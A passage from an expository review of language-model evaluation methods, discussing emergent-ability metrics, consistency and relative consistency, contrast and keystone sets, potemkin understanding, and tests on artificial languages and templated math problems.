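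"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. It used OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Scored by exact match, performance on the longer answers jumped at the largest model size. When the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved gradually. Adding more test questions also showed that the smaller models, which had seemed never to be right, were occasionally right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the abilities that researchers had listed as emergent appeared under either exact match or a metric that gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first.

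Schaeffer and colleagues then created leaps on purpose. They trained image classifiers of increasing size on handwritten digits. Accuracy rose smoothly with size, but when they gave credit only for classifying all K digits in a set correctly, a sudden "ability" appeared as K went from 1 to 5. In another experiment, they counted the images that a network could reconstruct with an error below a cutoff. That count has the same form as Weller and colleagues' competence formula, so C@T will produce leaps of this kind too. If errors are independent, C@90 rises from 4% to 68% as average accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, so a sharp rise in C@90 is not evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

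But a smoother metric isn't always a better one. Berti and colleagues point out that if a model answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, only one token is wrong, but the answer is 7,000 too low. The three correct digits are useless to someone who needs the sum. They also object that some of the curves look smooth only because Schaeffer and colleagues drew them on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% takes up little space. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the best metric depends on what people want, and that they never claimed language models can't have emergent abilities.

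Some turning points do remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and tracked their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Accuracy on the MMLU exam stayed at about 25%, the level of random guessing, until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which accuracy rose. A Chinese exam and two sets of mathematics problems had almost the same threshold.

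For the two exams, the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the right option, which can change by any small amount, but the turning point stayed where it was. They also used the Brier score, a squared error over all the options. It improved before the turning point, but only to 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of the four options the same probability. The curve still had a bend, with a long flat stretch followed by a fairly gradual climb rather than a sudden leap from failure to success.

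Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found something closer to a leap when they trained many copies of the same model from different random starting points. In one experiment, they made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, reset the last layers of each to different random values, and retrained them on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the mixture, the copies fell into two clusters. One scored near 0% on MMLU because those copies hadn't learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored 25% or more. The clusters also appeared when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the copies did differ in whether they had learned the format, although that is a smaller achievement than learning the subjects in the exam.

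In the same paper, small models learned to add long numbers. As the models grew, average accuracy over all the copies rose fairly smoothly, while the most common result jumped. The average hid two clusters of copies, much as an average over pairs can hide two clusters of tasks. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) reports a similar effect within a single training run. The total loss of a model learning to add three-digit numbers fell smoothly for most of the run. Separating the loss by example, and by the direction in which the model's parameters were changing, revealed sudden improvements on particular skills, such as carrying a digit. The total looked smooth because these improvements happened at different times.

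This weakens the claim that a good metric should move smoothly because the model does. Average scores on individual tasks may not move smoothly either. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend as the models' loss improved. (Lourie is also one of ZEST's creators.) Averages over many tasks are more predictable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) cites two studies in which researchers could predict a model's total benchmark score even though scores on individual tasks were noisy.

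Sun and Wang, whose work Berti and colleagues describe, provide the most favourable evidence for gradual change. They compared 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve, only curves that rose and dipped in waves. But pooling thousands of different models could smooth out leaps in any one family, just as pooling copies did for Zhao and colleagues. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported leaps but not all. A tester therefore can't establish how a model acquired a task from a leap in C@90 or a smooth average alone. Scores on each task at several stages of training or several model sizes are better evidence.

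### How much consistency a given accuracy implies

With only one set of results from one model, a tester can still check whether the model's errors cluster more than they would by chance. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) shows how to do this for the smallest possible groups, contrast sets made up of an original item and one edited version. Consistency, the share of groups with both items right, is a whole-task score with two inputs and a pass mark of 100%.

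Suppose there are n groups, and the model gets a of the 2n items right. Let c be the number of groups with both items right. If the right answers fell at random among the items, every way of placing them would be equally likely, and the number of ways is

M(a) = (2n choose a)

To count the ways that produce exactly c complete groups, first choose which c of the n groups are complete. They use up 2c right answers. The other a − 2c right answers must all go to different groups, because two in the same group would complete it, so choose a − 2c of the remaining n − c groups. In each of those, either of the two items may be the right one, which gives a factor of 2 per group. Multiplying these together gives

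m(c, a) = (n choose c) × (n − c choose a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c)

and the probability of c complete groups, given a right answers, is

P(c | a) = m(c, a) / M(a)

The value of c is at most a/2, since each complete group uses two right answers. If a is greater than n, c is at least a − n, because once every group has one right answer, each further one completes a group.

With 3 groups and 4 right answers, for example, there are 15 ways to place the answers. Twelve produce one complete group and three produce two, so the probabilities are 80% and 20%.

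Relative consistency is the probability that placing the same number of right answers at random would give a consistency no higher than the model's own. In the small example, a model with one complete group has a relative consistency of 80%, and a model with two has 100%. A value near zero means that almost any random placement would have completed more groups.

Johnson and Marasović illustrate the measure with two imaginary models and 100 groups. The chance level in the table is the average consistency over all random placements, a(a − 1) / (2n(2n − 1)), which is very close to the square of the accuracy.

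| | Accuracy | Consistency | Chance level | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 65% | 45% | 42% | 93.0% |
| Second model | 75% | 55% | 56% | 37.1% |

The second model is better for anyone who wants to use it, because its accuracy and consistency are both ten points higher. But its right answers occur together in the same group slightly less often than they would by chance, while the first model's do so more often than chance. Someone comparing two training methods might therefore prefer the first if they want to find out which one makes a model handle a whole group correctly.

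They also observe that, for any given accuracy, the likely values of consistency form "a very thin band", which leaves little room to improve consistency alone. At 65% accuracy and 100 groups, random placement completes between 38 and 46 groups about 95% of the time. The band is thin because the calculation assumes random placement. If real models fit that assumption, a tester who knew the accuracy could nearly predict the consistency, which would be strong support for the average. But the number of completed groups at this accuracy can range from 30 to 65, and experiments are needed to show how far real models stray from the band.

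Johnson and Marasović checked this with results that Gardner and colleagues had published for models from 2020 or earlier on four contrast sets. Each set tests a different skill: parsing the grammar of a sentence, judging whether a statement supports a claim (PERSPECTRUM), applying what a passage explains to a new situation (ROPES), and using common sense about time (MC-TACO).

| Contrast set | Groups | Accuracy | Consistency | Chance level | Relative consistency |
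|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence parsing | 150 | 55.3% | 17.3% | 31% | about 0% |
| PERSPECTRUM | 217 | 88.0% | 78.8% | 77% | 97.6% |
| ROPES | 974 | 40.1% | 17.6% | 16% | 97.8% |
| MC-TACO | 646 | 26.0% | 8.0% | 7% | 95.2% |

The parser and the ROPES model have almost the same consistency, 17.3% and 17.6%, but the parser completed far fewer groups than it would have if its right answers had been spread at random across the groups, while the ROPES model completed slightly more. A parser could score this far below chance by ignoring the edits. If an edit changes the right answer and the model repeats its old one, it gets at most one of the two items right. A model that did this in every group could reach 50% accuracy with a consistency of zero.

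The parsing result is more secure than the other three because it could withstand a larger error in the accuracy estimate. Gardner and colleagues reported one accuracy figure for the original items and one for the edited items, but the first covered the full original test set, not just the items they had edited. Johnson and Marasović averaged the two figures, assuming that the items chosen for editing were typical of the full set. If the ROPES model's accuracy on the grouped items was 42% rather than 40.1%, its consistency was exactly at chance. The parser's accuracy would have to be wrong by nearly 14 points for its consistency to be at chance.

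The ROPES row also shows that relative consistency is easy to misread. The model's consistency is only 1.5 points above chance, but its relative consistency is 97.8%, because with 974 groups even a small excess is unlikely to be luck. Like a significance test, relative consistency measures how unlikely the clustering would be under random placement, not how large it is. To measure the size, a tester can subtract the chance level from the consistency.

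Doing so changes the interpretation of another of their examples. Dua and colleagues had trained T5 on ROPES in the ordinary way and then with an added objective that compared the items within a group. Accuracy rose from 65.7% to 76.6% and consistency from 52.1% to 64.7%. Relative consistency was 100% both times, which Johnson and Marasović take as a sign that the added objective improved consistency in the right way. But a measure already at 100% can't rise. The chance level rose from about 43% to about 59%, more than consistency did, so the higher accuracy is enough to account for the gain in consistency.

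The clearest evidence that accuracy doesn't determine consistency comes from CondaQA, a set of reading questions about negation in which each passage has several edited versions. Johnson and Marasović trained one model, UnifiedQA-v2, and scored it on pairs made with different kinds of edits. When the edit only reworded the negation, accuracy was 66.3% and consistency was 58.2%. When the edit changed what the passage negated, accuracy was about the same, at 66.8%, but consistency was only 42.9%.

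They give a longer formula for groups of more than two but recommend pairs, since results for larger groups are harder to interpret. For tasks with 20 inputs, a tester can make the same comparison without a formula by randomly shuffling the model's right and wrong answers among all the task-input pairs in the test and recalculating C@90 after each shuffle. Shuffling leaves the average accuracy unchanged but removes any clustering, so the difference between the real C@90 and the recalculated values is due to clustering.

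### Easy tasks and learned rules

Random placement treats every item as equally difficult. Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that real items aren't, and this limits what anyone can conclude from a high relative consistency. Suppose that the items in some groups are easier than those in others, and that within a group the two answers have no connection. If the model's chance of a right answer is r in a given group, its chance of getting both right is r². Averaged over all groups, this gives

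expected consistency = (average accuracy)² + (variance of r between groups)

Any spread in difficulty between groups raises consistency above the chance level. The imaginary model with 65% accuracy and 45% consistency could have an 82% chance of a right answer in half of the groups and a 48% chance in the other half. It would then average 65% and get both items right in about 45% of groups. Its relative consistency of 93.0% would come from the difference in difficulty between groups, even if the model had learned no rule that covers both items.

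Whole-task scores have the same weakness. The model with 95% accuracy on half of its tasks and 65% on the other half had a C@90 of 47% instead of 21%, calculated without any assumption about rules. The model may have learned the right decision function for the first half, or those tasks may have had more passages that a crude method would get right. The distinction matters little to the camper who wants a list of campgrounds, as long as the new pages resemble the ones in the test, but it does matter to anyone who takes a pass as evidence that the model has understood the description or who expects it to handle different kinds of pages.

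One way to separate the two is to estimate difficulty from other models' results. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) does this for a related problem, whether language-model agents are more often right on questions where repeated runs take the same steps. Easy questions could produce this link, because agents tend to be both consistent and right on them. The paper therefore sorts 200 questions by the average correctness of all four models tested. Among the 32 questions of medium difficulty, every model was still right more often where its runs were more consistent, by 7 to 34 points, although each comparison rested on only a few questions.

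A tester could treat C@90 the same way by shuffling a model's answers only among tasks that are about equally hard for other models. Any remaining clustering would be particular to that model. But this method can remove too much. If several models have all learned the right rule for a task, the task will look easy and the tester will discount a real success. The method also can't distinguish a correct rule from a shortcut. If one model answers the waterfall question by looking for the word "waterfall", others may do the same, and the question will look equally easy for all of them until the tester adds passages on which that rule fails.

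## The case for choosing inputs that expose a wrong rule

Only 5 of the 20 waterfall passages, those with a waterfall but no hike, exposed word-matching. Another tester could easily collect 20 passages with none of that kind. A model that follows the wrong rule, word-matching, would then answer every passage correctly and get a perfect score on both average accuracy and C@90.

Suppose that a wrong rule gives wrong answers on a share g of ordinary inputs. The chance that n inputs drawn at random all miss the problem is

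(1 − g)ⁿ

If g is 5% and n is 20, the chance of seeing no mistake is 36%. A wrong rule is even more likely to pass if the pass mark allows some mistakes. If the score within a task is accuracy and the pass mark is 90%, a model can make two mistakes in 20 and still pass, so a rule that fails on 5% of inputs passes about 92% of the time. With 100 random inputs, the chance of seeing no mistake falls below 1%. But extra inputs don't help if the tester's way of collecting them leaves out the cases where the two rules differ, because g is then zero in the test, however large it is when people use the model.

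A rule that fails on one input in 20 may be acceptable to someone who only wants to count mistakes, provided that later inputs resemble the test. It is more worrying if the same cases fail every time. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested language models on eligibility rules, including rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". Leading models got all 43 scenarios right for a UK immigration requirement that offers several alternative routes. On an invented law for certifying spacecraft, with exceptions nested three deep, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 scenarios right in March 2026. The researchers ran each of the seven failed scenarios ten more times, and the model gave no right answers in 70 attempts. Its accuracy on the original 68 scenarios was 90%, but it would almost certainly have wrongly refused an applicant in any of those seven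 positions.

They then wrote a prompt aimed at this fault. Wrong refusals fell from 7 to 4, but the model now wrongly approved 20 applicants and its accuracy dropped to 65%. A tester who had rerun only the seven failures would have seen an improvement, so the chosen inputs have to include both applicants who should be approved and applicants who should be refused. By April most of the original failures had disappeared, although the model's name hadn't changed. Simpson and his co-authors work for Aethis, which offers its own rule engine as the alternative, and they designed the spacecraft scenarios to bring out this kind of failure, so the 10% error rate doesn't show how often models misapply laws in general.

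### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues explain the problem of missing cases with a picture. Every possible input is a point on a sheet of paper, coloured by its right answer, and the true boundary between the colours twists. The habits of the people who build a dataset leave parts of the sheet empty. If the boundary twists in those parts, a much simpler line separates the remaining points. Developers usually split one collection at random into training and test items, so the test has the same empty parts and the simple line scores well on it.

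SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, has gaps of this kind. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, though they often appear in contradictions. A model can use these words to guess the label without comparing the sentences. More pairs from the same workers would probably have the same gaps.

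Nobody can fill every gap, so Gardner and colleagues fill the area around individual test items. They define a decision boundary as the division of all inputs into labels, which they write as a set of pairs (x, y). The local decision boundary around an item x is then

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where d is a measure of distance between two inputs and ε is a small limit. A contrast set is any sample from this local region, usually of items with y′ ≠ y. In practice nobody has a formula for d that works on sentences, so an expert decides what counts as a small edit.

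One of their edits changes the ending of "They demanded talks with local US commanders" to "with great urgency". This makes "with" belong to "demanded" rather than "talks". The parser they tested almost never changed its attachment when the ending changed, which is why its consistency was very low. Any particular three-word sequence is rare, so an ordinary test set would seldom contain two sentences that share one but need different answers.

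The writer of a contrast set edits an input so that the right answer changes, then checks whether the model's answer changes with it. Adversarial examples differ in that they are altered to change the model's answer while the right answer stays the same.

### Who writes the edits

Gardner and colleagues want the researchers who built a dataset to write its contrast sets, preferably before releasing the dataset. The researchers first list the abilities the dataset should test, then edit items from the test set with that list in mind. Paid crowd workers are a poorer choice because the distinctions that matter are hard to explain to them. Software can reword a sentence without changing its answer, but it usually can't make an edit that changes the answer unless it can already do the task.

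They also advise against watching a model's answers while editing. Writers who do so start to target that model's faults, and the finished set is less informative about other models. But they allow writers to try a model on a few early edits to learn which abilities are worth the effort.

Researchers have begun to let language models write test items, and *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) shows one risk of doing so. The paper presents a 416-item contrast set in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, to test whether a moderation system can tell a person who uses a misogynistic phrase from one who quotes or condemns it. The language model that wrote the items also classified them, without seeing the labels, and got all 416 right. The paper counts this as independent support for the labels, but the support is weak. A model will tend to write clear examples of whatever rule it follows,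 and a gap in its rule would leave the same gap in the items.

The answer key can also omit acceptable answers. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list all acceptable answers. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Opus scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging on one kind of problem. At listing, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower and Opus 0.08 lower. Both also had a large gap between judging and listing on code. A tester who relies on a model's list may therefore mark wrong a right answer that the same model would have accepted if asked to judge it.

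### What contrast sets found in 2020

For most datasets, each edit took an expert one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items. Edits for the parser took up to 15 minutes each, because few sentences allowed the right kind of change and the annotator had to redo part of the grammatical analysis.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested one model on each, choosing models that were among the best at the time.

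| Dataset | What the model must do | Edits per original | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Check a sentence against two photographs | 2.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Tell a good film review from a bad one | 1 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Say which of two events came first | 1.7 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Parse a sentence | 1 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
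| PERSPECTRUM | Say whether a statement supports a claim | 1 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Count and calculate from a passage | 1.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Work out whom or what a passage refers to | 1.7 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Apply a passage to a new situation | 1 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Use common sense about time | 1 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

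Every score fell, by between 5 and 26 points. The models are old, so the numbers are only of historical interest. The rows are hard to compare because the datasets use different metrics and their contrast sets differ in size. The BoolQ model had to get nearly six items right per set and did so 59% of the time, while the NLVR2 model had to get about three right and did so 30% of the time.

The models might have scored lower on the edited items because those items were harder. To check, the researchers answered at least 100 original items and their edited versions from each of four datasets, and nobody answered items they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb (the models' fell by 9.6), 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM (4.6), 3.0 on ROPES (15.2) and 6.8 on Quoref (15.1). Greater difficulty explains almost none of the models' drop on IMDb, but on Quoref people lost nearly half as much as the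 model did.

A writer who records the purpose of each edit can also see where a model goes wrong. On a sample of 100 DROP edits, the model's F1 was 67.5 when the edit added a reasoning step and 47.3 when it changed the order of events. An average over ordinary questions wouldn't separate these two abilities.

Grouping edited items with their originals still reveals errors in newer models that average accuracy hides. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) made successive edits to logic problems and found that accuracy barely changed for most models, although individual answers kept flipping. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was more consistent than the smaller open models. Its answers hardly changed on a set of simple ordering puzzles but still changed on AR-LSAT, a set of harder problems from the law-school admission test.

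Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". A failure proves that a model's boundary is wrong near that item, but a success doesn't prove that the boundary is right, because nobody can write and label every input nearby. The same is true of an ordinary test set. If a yes-or-no task has N possible inputs and a model has answered n of them correctly, 2ᴺ⁻ⁿ decision functions still fit its answers, and all but one are wrong on at least one input.

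### Keystone sets

Success would prove more if a tester knew which wrong functions to expect. This is the idea behind the keystone sets of Mancoridis and colleagues, which also have a formal definition. Let X be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as definitions and examples. Let f be an interpretation of the concept, f\* the correct one, and F_h the small set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone set S is a smallest set of strings from X for which

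if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

For each human misunderstanding, S contains at least one string that exposes it. For example, suppose a model could have learned only the correct rule for the waterfall question, one of the three word-matching rules in the table, or a constant answer.

| Passage | Right answer | "Yes" if "waterfall" appears | "Yes" if "trail" appears | "Yes" if both appear |
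|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trail leads to the waterfall. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drivers can see the waterfall from the road. | Not answerable | Yes | Not answerable | Not answerable |
| A trail leads to the canyon. | Not answerable | Not answerable | Yes | Not answerable |
| A trail leads to the canyon, and drivers can see the waterfall from the road. | Not answerable | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The long passage exposes all three word-matching rules and the rule of always answering "Yes". The passage about a trail to the waterfall exposes the rule of always answering "not answerable", which the long passage doesn't. Those two passages are a keystone set for this list of rules because together they expose every rule on it, which 20 ordinary passages might fail to do.

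A perfect score rules out only those wrong rules that would fail on at least one passage in the list. A model that answers "Yes" whenever a passage contains the words "trail leads to the waterfall" gets all four passages right, but it would fail on "Walk half a mile upstream to reach the falls", which is not in the list.

Mancoridis and colleagues write F_l for the set of interpretations that language models might hold. If F_l is the same as the human set F_h, an exam that works for people also works for models. The exam would also work if models had only some of the human misunderstandings. But if models have misunderstandings that people don't, a model can pass every question in the keystone set and still hold a wrong interpretation. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend, and call each string that such a model gets wrong a potemkin.

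They accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on further questions of the same kind. But they dispute the further conclusion that the model can use the concept elsewhere.

### Testing models that can give the definition

In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to complete a verse with a word to rhyme with "out", it chose "soft". It then recognised, when asked, that the two words don't rhyme. The researchers argue that no person would give this combination of answers.

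To measure how common such failures are, the study tested whether models that could define a concept correctly could also use it. It covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The seven models had to classify examples as fitting a concept or not, generate examples that met extra conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit.

The researchers then calculated a potemkin rate from the share of wrong answers a model gave about concepts it had defined correctly. The overall rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing.

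These three numbers are not on the same scale. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no classification question is wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the classification error to make guessing equal 1:

classification rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27% of the answers were wrong. They didn't double the figures for generation and editing, where 0.40 means that 40% of the answers were wrong. (The conference version by Mancoridis and colleagues gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, but its rates for the seven models average 0.55.)

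Undoing the scaling and averaging over the seven models gives these error rates for each subject.

| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were best at classifying game theory and worst at generating it. One likely reason is that the generation task required more than understanding the concept. A prompt might ask for a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. A model could understand Pareto optimality and still make a mistake building the table. Each model also gave at most nine game-theory answers in this part of the experiment, so its individual rate is very uncertain.

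The psychology results have a different weakness. The models classified examples from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists decided whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority answer became the label. A post rarely gives enough context to settle this, so some of the models' 35% error may reflect debatable labels.

### A procedure without human graders

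The second experiment needs no new human labels. A model first answers a question from the MMLU exam. If it is right, it writes five more questions about the same concept and answers them. The same model then grades each answer in a separate conversation. The researchers also have it add a subtle error to some answers, so that a model that marks everything correct doesn't get a perfect score. They count a potemkin whenever the grade differs from the expected one.

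In one example, Claude wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather. It answered that the two were third cousins, which is correct because they share great-great-grandparents. Claude then graded the answer as wrong. The procedure counts this as a failure to understand because either the answer or the grade must be mistaken.

The overall rate was 0.62, again doubled, so the grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because it misses cases where a model makes a mistake and then approves it. This assumes that every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept, but some may have other causes. The grading prompt tells the model to accept an answer only if its reasoning is completely correct, so a strict grader could reject a right answer over a side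 issue. A model might also fail to make an answer wrong when told to, in which case a correct grade would count as a potemkin.

In a simpler check, the researchers asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later asked them whether it fitted. The two responses disagreed in 11% of cases, a doubled rate of 0.22. Disagreement ranged from about 2% of cases for o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, to 32% for GPT-4o. In the MMLU procedure, however, o3-mini's graded answers disagreed 33% of the time, against 23% for GPT-4o. A model that is consistent about its own examples can therefore still contradict itself on exam answers.

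### Objections to the potemkin result

*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, correctly defining a concept doesn't prove that even a person understands it, and the experiment shows only that defining a concept is easier than using it.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this. In a simulation, they required a model to define a concept correctly and classify up to four examples correctly. They then checked whether it classified ten more examples without error, which amounts to a whole-task score with a pass mark of 100%. When only the definition was required, models passed for 19% of concepts. Adding four examples raised the figure to 40%. The researchers call this gain modest. It more than doubled the pass rate, but models still misclassified at least one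 of the ten examples for 60% of concepts.

The simulation only partly answers the objection. The four added questions were more examples from the same classification task, and nobody had designed them to rule out particular misunderstandings. A model with 73% accuracy would get four in a row right about 28% of the time even if its errors were independent. Four carefully chosen questions might have been much better at separating the models that understood a concept from those that didn't.

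The post's author also objects that nobody gave people the same tests. This is the most serious gap, because the definition of a potemkin refers to how people misunderstand. The error rates of 27% and 40% include mistakes on hard payoff tables and ambiguous Reddit posts, which people might make too. The author doubts that people would do as badly as the models. That seems reasonable for haikus but less certain for naming the bias in a stranger's complaint.

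A third complaint is that doubling the errors makes the results look worse. Doubling does make them harder to read. But the researchers doubled only the classification errors, while the post also halves the figures for generation and editing, arriving at 20% for each.

Lenient grading could also inflate the results. The researchers judged the definitions themselves, and if they accepted some poor ones, later failures would look like potemkins even though the model had never defined the concept properly. They also graded the literary examples. But a program graded the game-theory answers in generation and editing, and errors there were at least as common, so lenient or harsh grading of examples can't be the whole explanation.

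A more direct test is to falsify a definition and see whether a model accepts it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) did this with technical terms and found 69 falsified definitions that every model accepted. Of these, 62 changed the structure of the definition, for example by dropping a qualifier. One definition described systems in which the interaction between user and system resembles a human conversation, and the falsified version left out the user and the system. Two reasoning models both accepted another 78 falsified definitions that at least one model without reasoning rejected, sometimes because the reasoning models filled in the missing part themselves. A careful person would miss some of these edits too, but a model that recites a definition correctly may not notice when an important part of it is missing.

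### Whether newer models misunderstand as people do

Nobody appears to have repeated the potemkin experiment on models from 2026, but several recent studies bear on its assumption that models and people make mistakes in the same ways.

*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) compared three models with 267 first-year students on physics questions about relative motion. The researchers asked each model every question 30 times. GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer 97% of the time on one wording of a question that 87% of students got right. An exam designed around students' mistakes would have little reason to include such an easy question, and so would miss this error.

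Results from whole exams are more mixed. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites studies in which models preserved much of the human ordering of questions from easy to hard, but the extent varied widely between subjects and tests. On a Brazilian school exam with 1,031 questions, ten models consistently underestimated how hard the questions were for people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models agreed more with each other about difficulty, but not with students. If models and people found the same questions hard, that would be only weak evidence of shared misunderstandings, because two groups can find a question equally hard for different reasons.

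Models may have few misunderstandings, even if these differ from human ones. A single wrong idea seems a plausible explanation for one result in *Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct* (2026). The researchers gave GPT-5.5 the source code of a database's rules and 100 states of the database, half of them legal, and asked it to judge whether each was legal. With reasoning set to high, it judged all 100 illegal. It would have scored 100% on a test made only of illegal states.

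In a follow-up, the researchers found that the model had misread parts of the rules, such as the convention for a record's starting state. A mistake like that could make every legal state look illegal. If so, testing one legal state would have exposed a mistake that testing 1,000 more illegal ones would not.

### A perfect score on the 25 most frequent strings

Artificial languages offer a cleaner test because the tester knows the right rule exactly and can use a program to produce as many inputs as needed. In one such language, AⁿBⁿ, each string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb or aaabbb. McCoy and Griffiths first trained a neural network on many artificial languages, hoping to give it a preference for simple rules. They reported that it then learned new languages about as well as a program that searches explicitly for simple rules.

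Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, argue that the original paper's score hides a failure to learn the rule. The score, a form of F1, measured how many of a language's 25 most frequent strings the network produced, and how many of the network's 25 most frequent strings belonged to the language.

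In their version of AⁿBⁿ, a string with n a's occurs with probability

(1/3) × (2/3)ⁿ⁻¹

The 25 most frequent strings are therefore those with n from 1 to 25. They make up 99.996% of the strings the language produces, so they form a highly representative test. After training on 1,000 strings, none with n above 16, the network scored perfectly on this test.

Well and colleagues then tried every n from 1 to 1,000 and checked whether the network ended the string at the right place. It did so up to n = 38, but stopped too early on every longer string, by a growing margin. Strings that long have a probability of (2/3)³⁸, or about one in 5 million, so a tester who drew strings at random would almost never see the failure.

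More training strings improved the score but did not correct the rule the network learned. A network trained on 10 strings scored 0.68 but counted correctly up to 51, further than the network with the perfect score. Even with 100,000 training strings, the network failed beyond 45. It could have represented the correct rule, since other work has proved that networks of this type can count.

The original claim was that the network learned as the rule-searching program does, and that program handles any n. Testing this claim requires long strings, even if they rarely occur. The network's failures hardly matter to someone who only needs to predict ordinary strings. Nor did the network simply memorise its training data, since it counted correctly to more than twice the largest n it had seen.

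A large test can also contain very little variety. In another experiment, Well and colleagues measured the network's loss on a million test strings from each of 56 languages. One language's test set contained only ten distinct strings, and nearly 96% of the million were "a" or "aa", both of which the network had seen in training. The network's loss tended to be lower on languages whose test strings overlapped more with the training strings.

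Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, make a similar criticism of a network by Lake and Baroni that learns invented words from a few examples. Some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations, such as repeating a disc three times. Lake and Baroni's main evaluation used languages built from the same three operations, with different words for them. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network did poorly on rules even slightly different from those in its training data, and that it was inconsistent on many problems of the kind it had trained on.

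They also describe a case in which testing can establish the whole decision function. Suppose a language has two names, one verb and four possible sentences, one for each way of filling the two places around the verb. A tester can try all four, and a system that gets them right has the correct function for that language. The system might still work from a list of four memorised sentences, with no representation of names or verbs. The test can't distinguish it from a system that combines the words by a rule, but adding a third name would reveal the difference.

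## Whether failures on variants of a problem are failures to generalise

Alicia and Beth live 45 miles apart and cycle towards each other, Alicia at 18 miles per hour and Beth at 12. Suppose a model correctly works out that they meet 27 miles from Alicia's home, but gets the meeting point wrong when Alicia rides at 14 and Beth at 16. Someone who gives credit only when every input is answered correctly will say that the model hasn't learned to solve this kind of problem. Someone who defends average accuracy may see one mistake among many right answers. Someone who cares most about the choice of inputs will ask what made the second pair of speeds different.

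The wrong answer has at least four possible explanations, and only the first two are failures to generalise. The model may lack the rule and have solved the first version by a method that doesn't carry over. It may have memorised the answer 27, since old contest papers are easy to find online. It may have learned the rule but misapplied it here. Or the variant may be faulty, with a wrong reference answer or wording that doesn't make sense.

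### From a problem to a template

The cycling problem comes from an American school contest. Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, turned it into a template by replacing Alicia's speed with a variable X, which ranges from 10 to 20, and Beth's speed with 30 − X. The right answer then becomes a formula:

distance from Alicia's home = 45 × X / (X + (30 − X)) = 1.5 × X

The template serves as the task description, and each value of X is an input. A tester can generate as many inputs as the range of X allows and calculate the right answer to each, whereas every item in a contrast set needs an expert.

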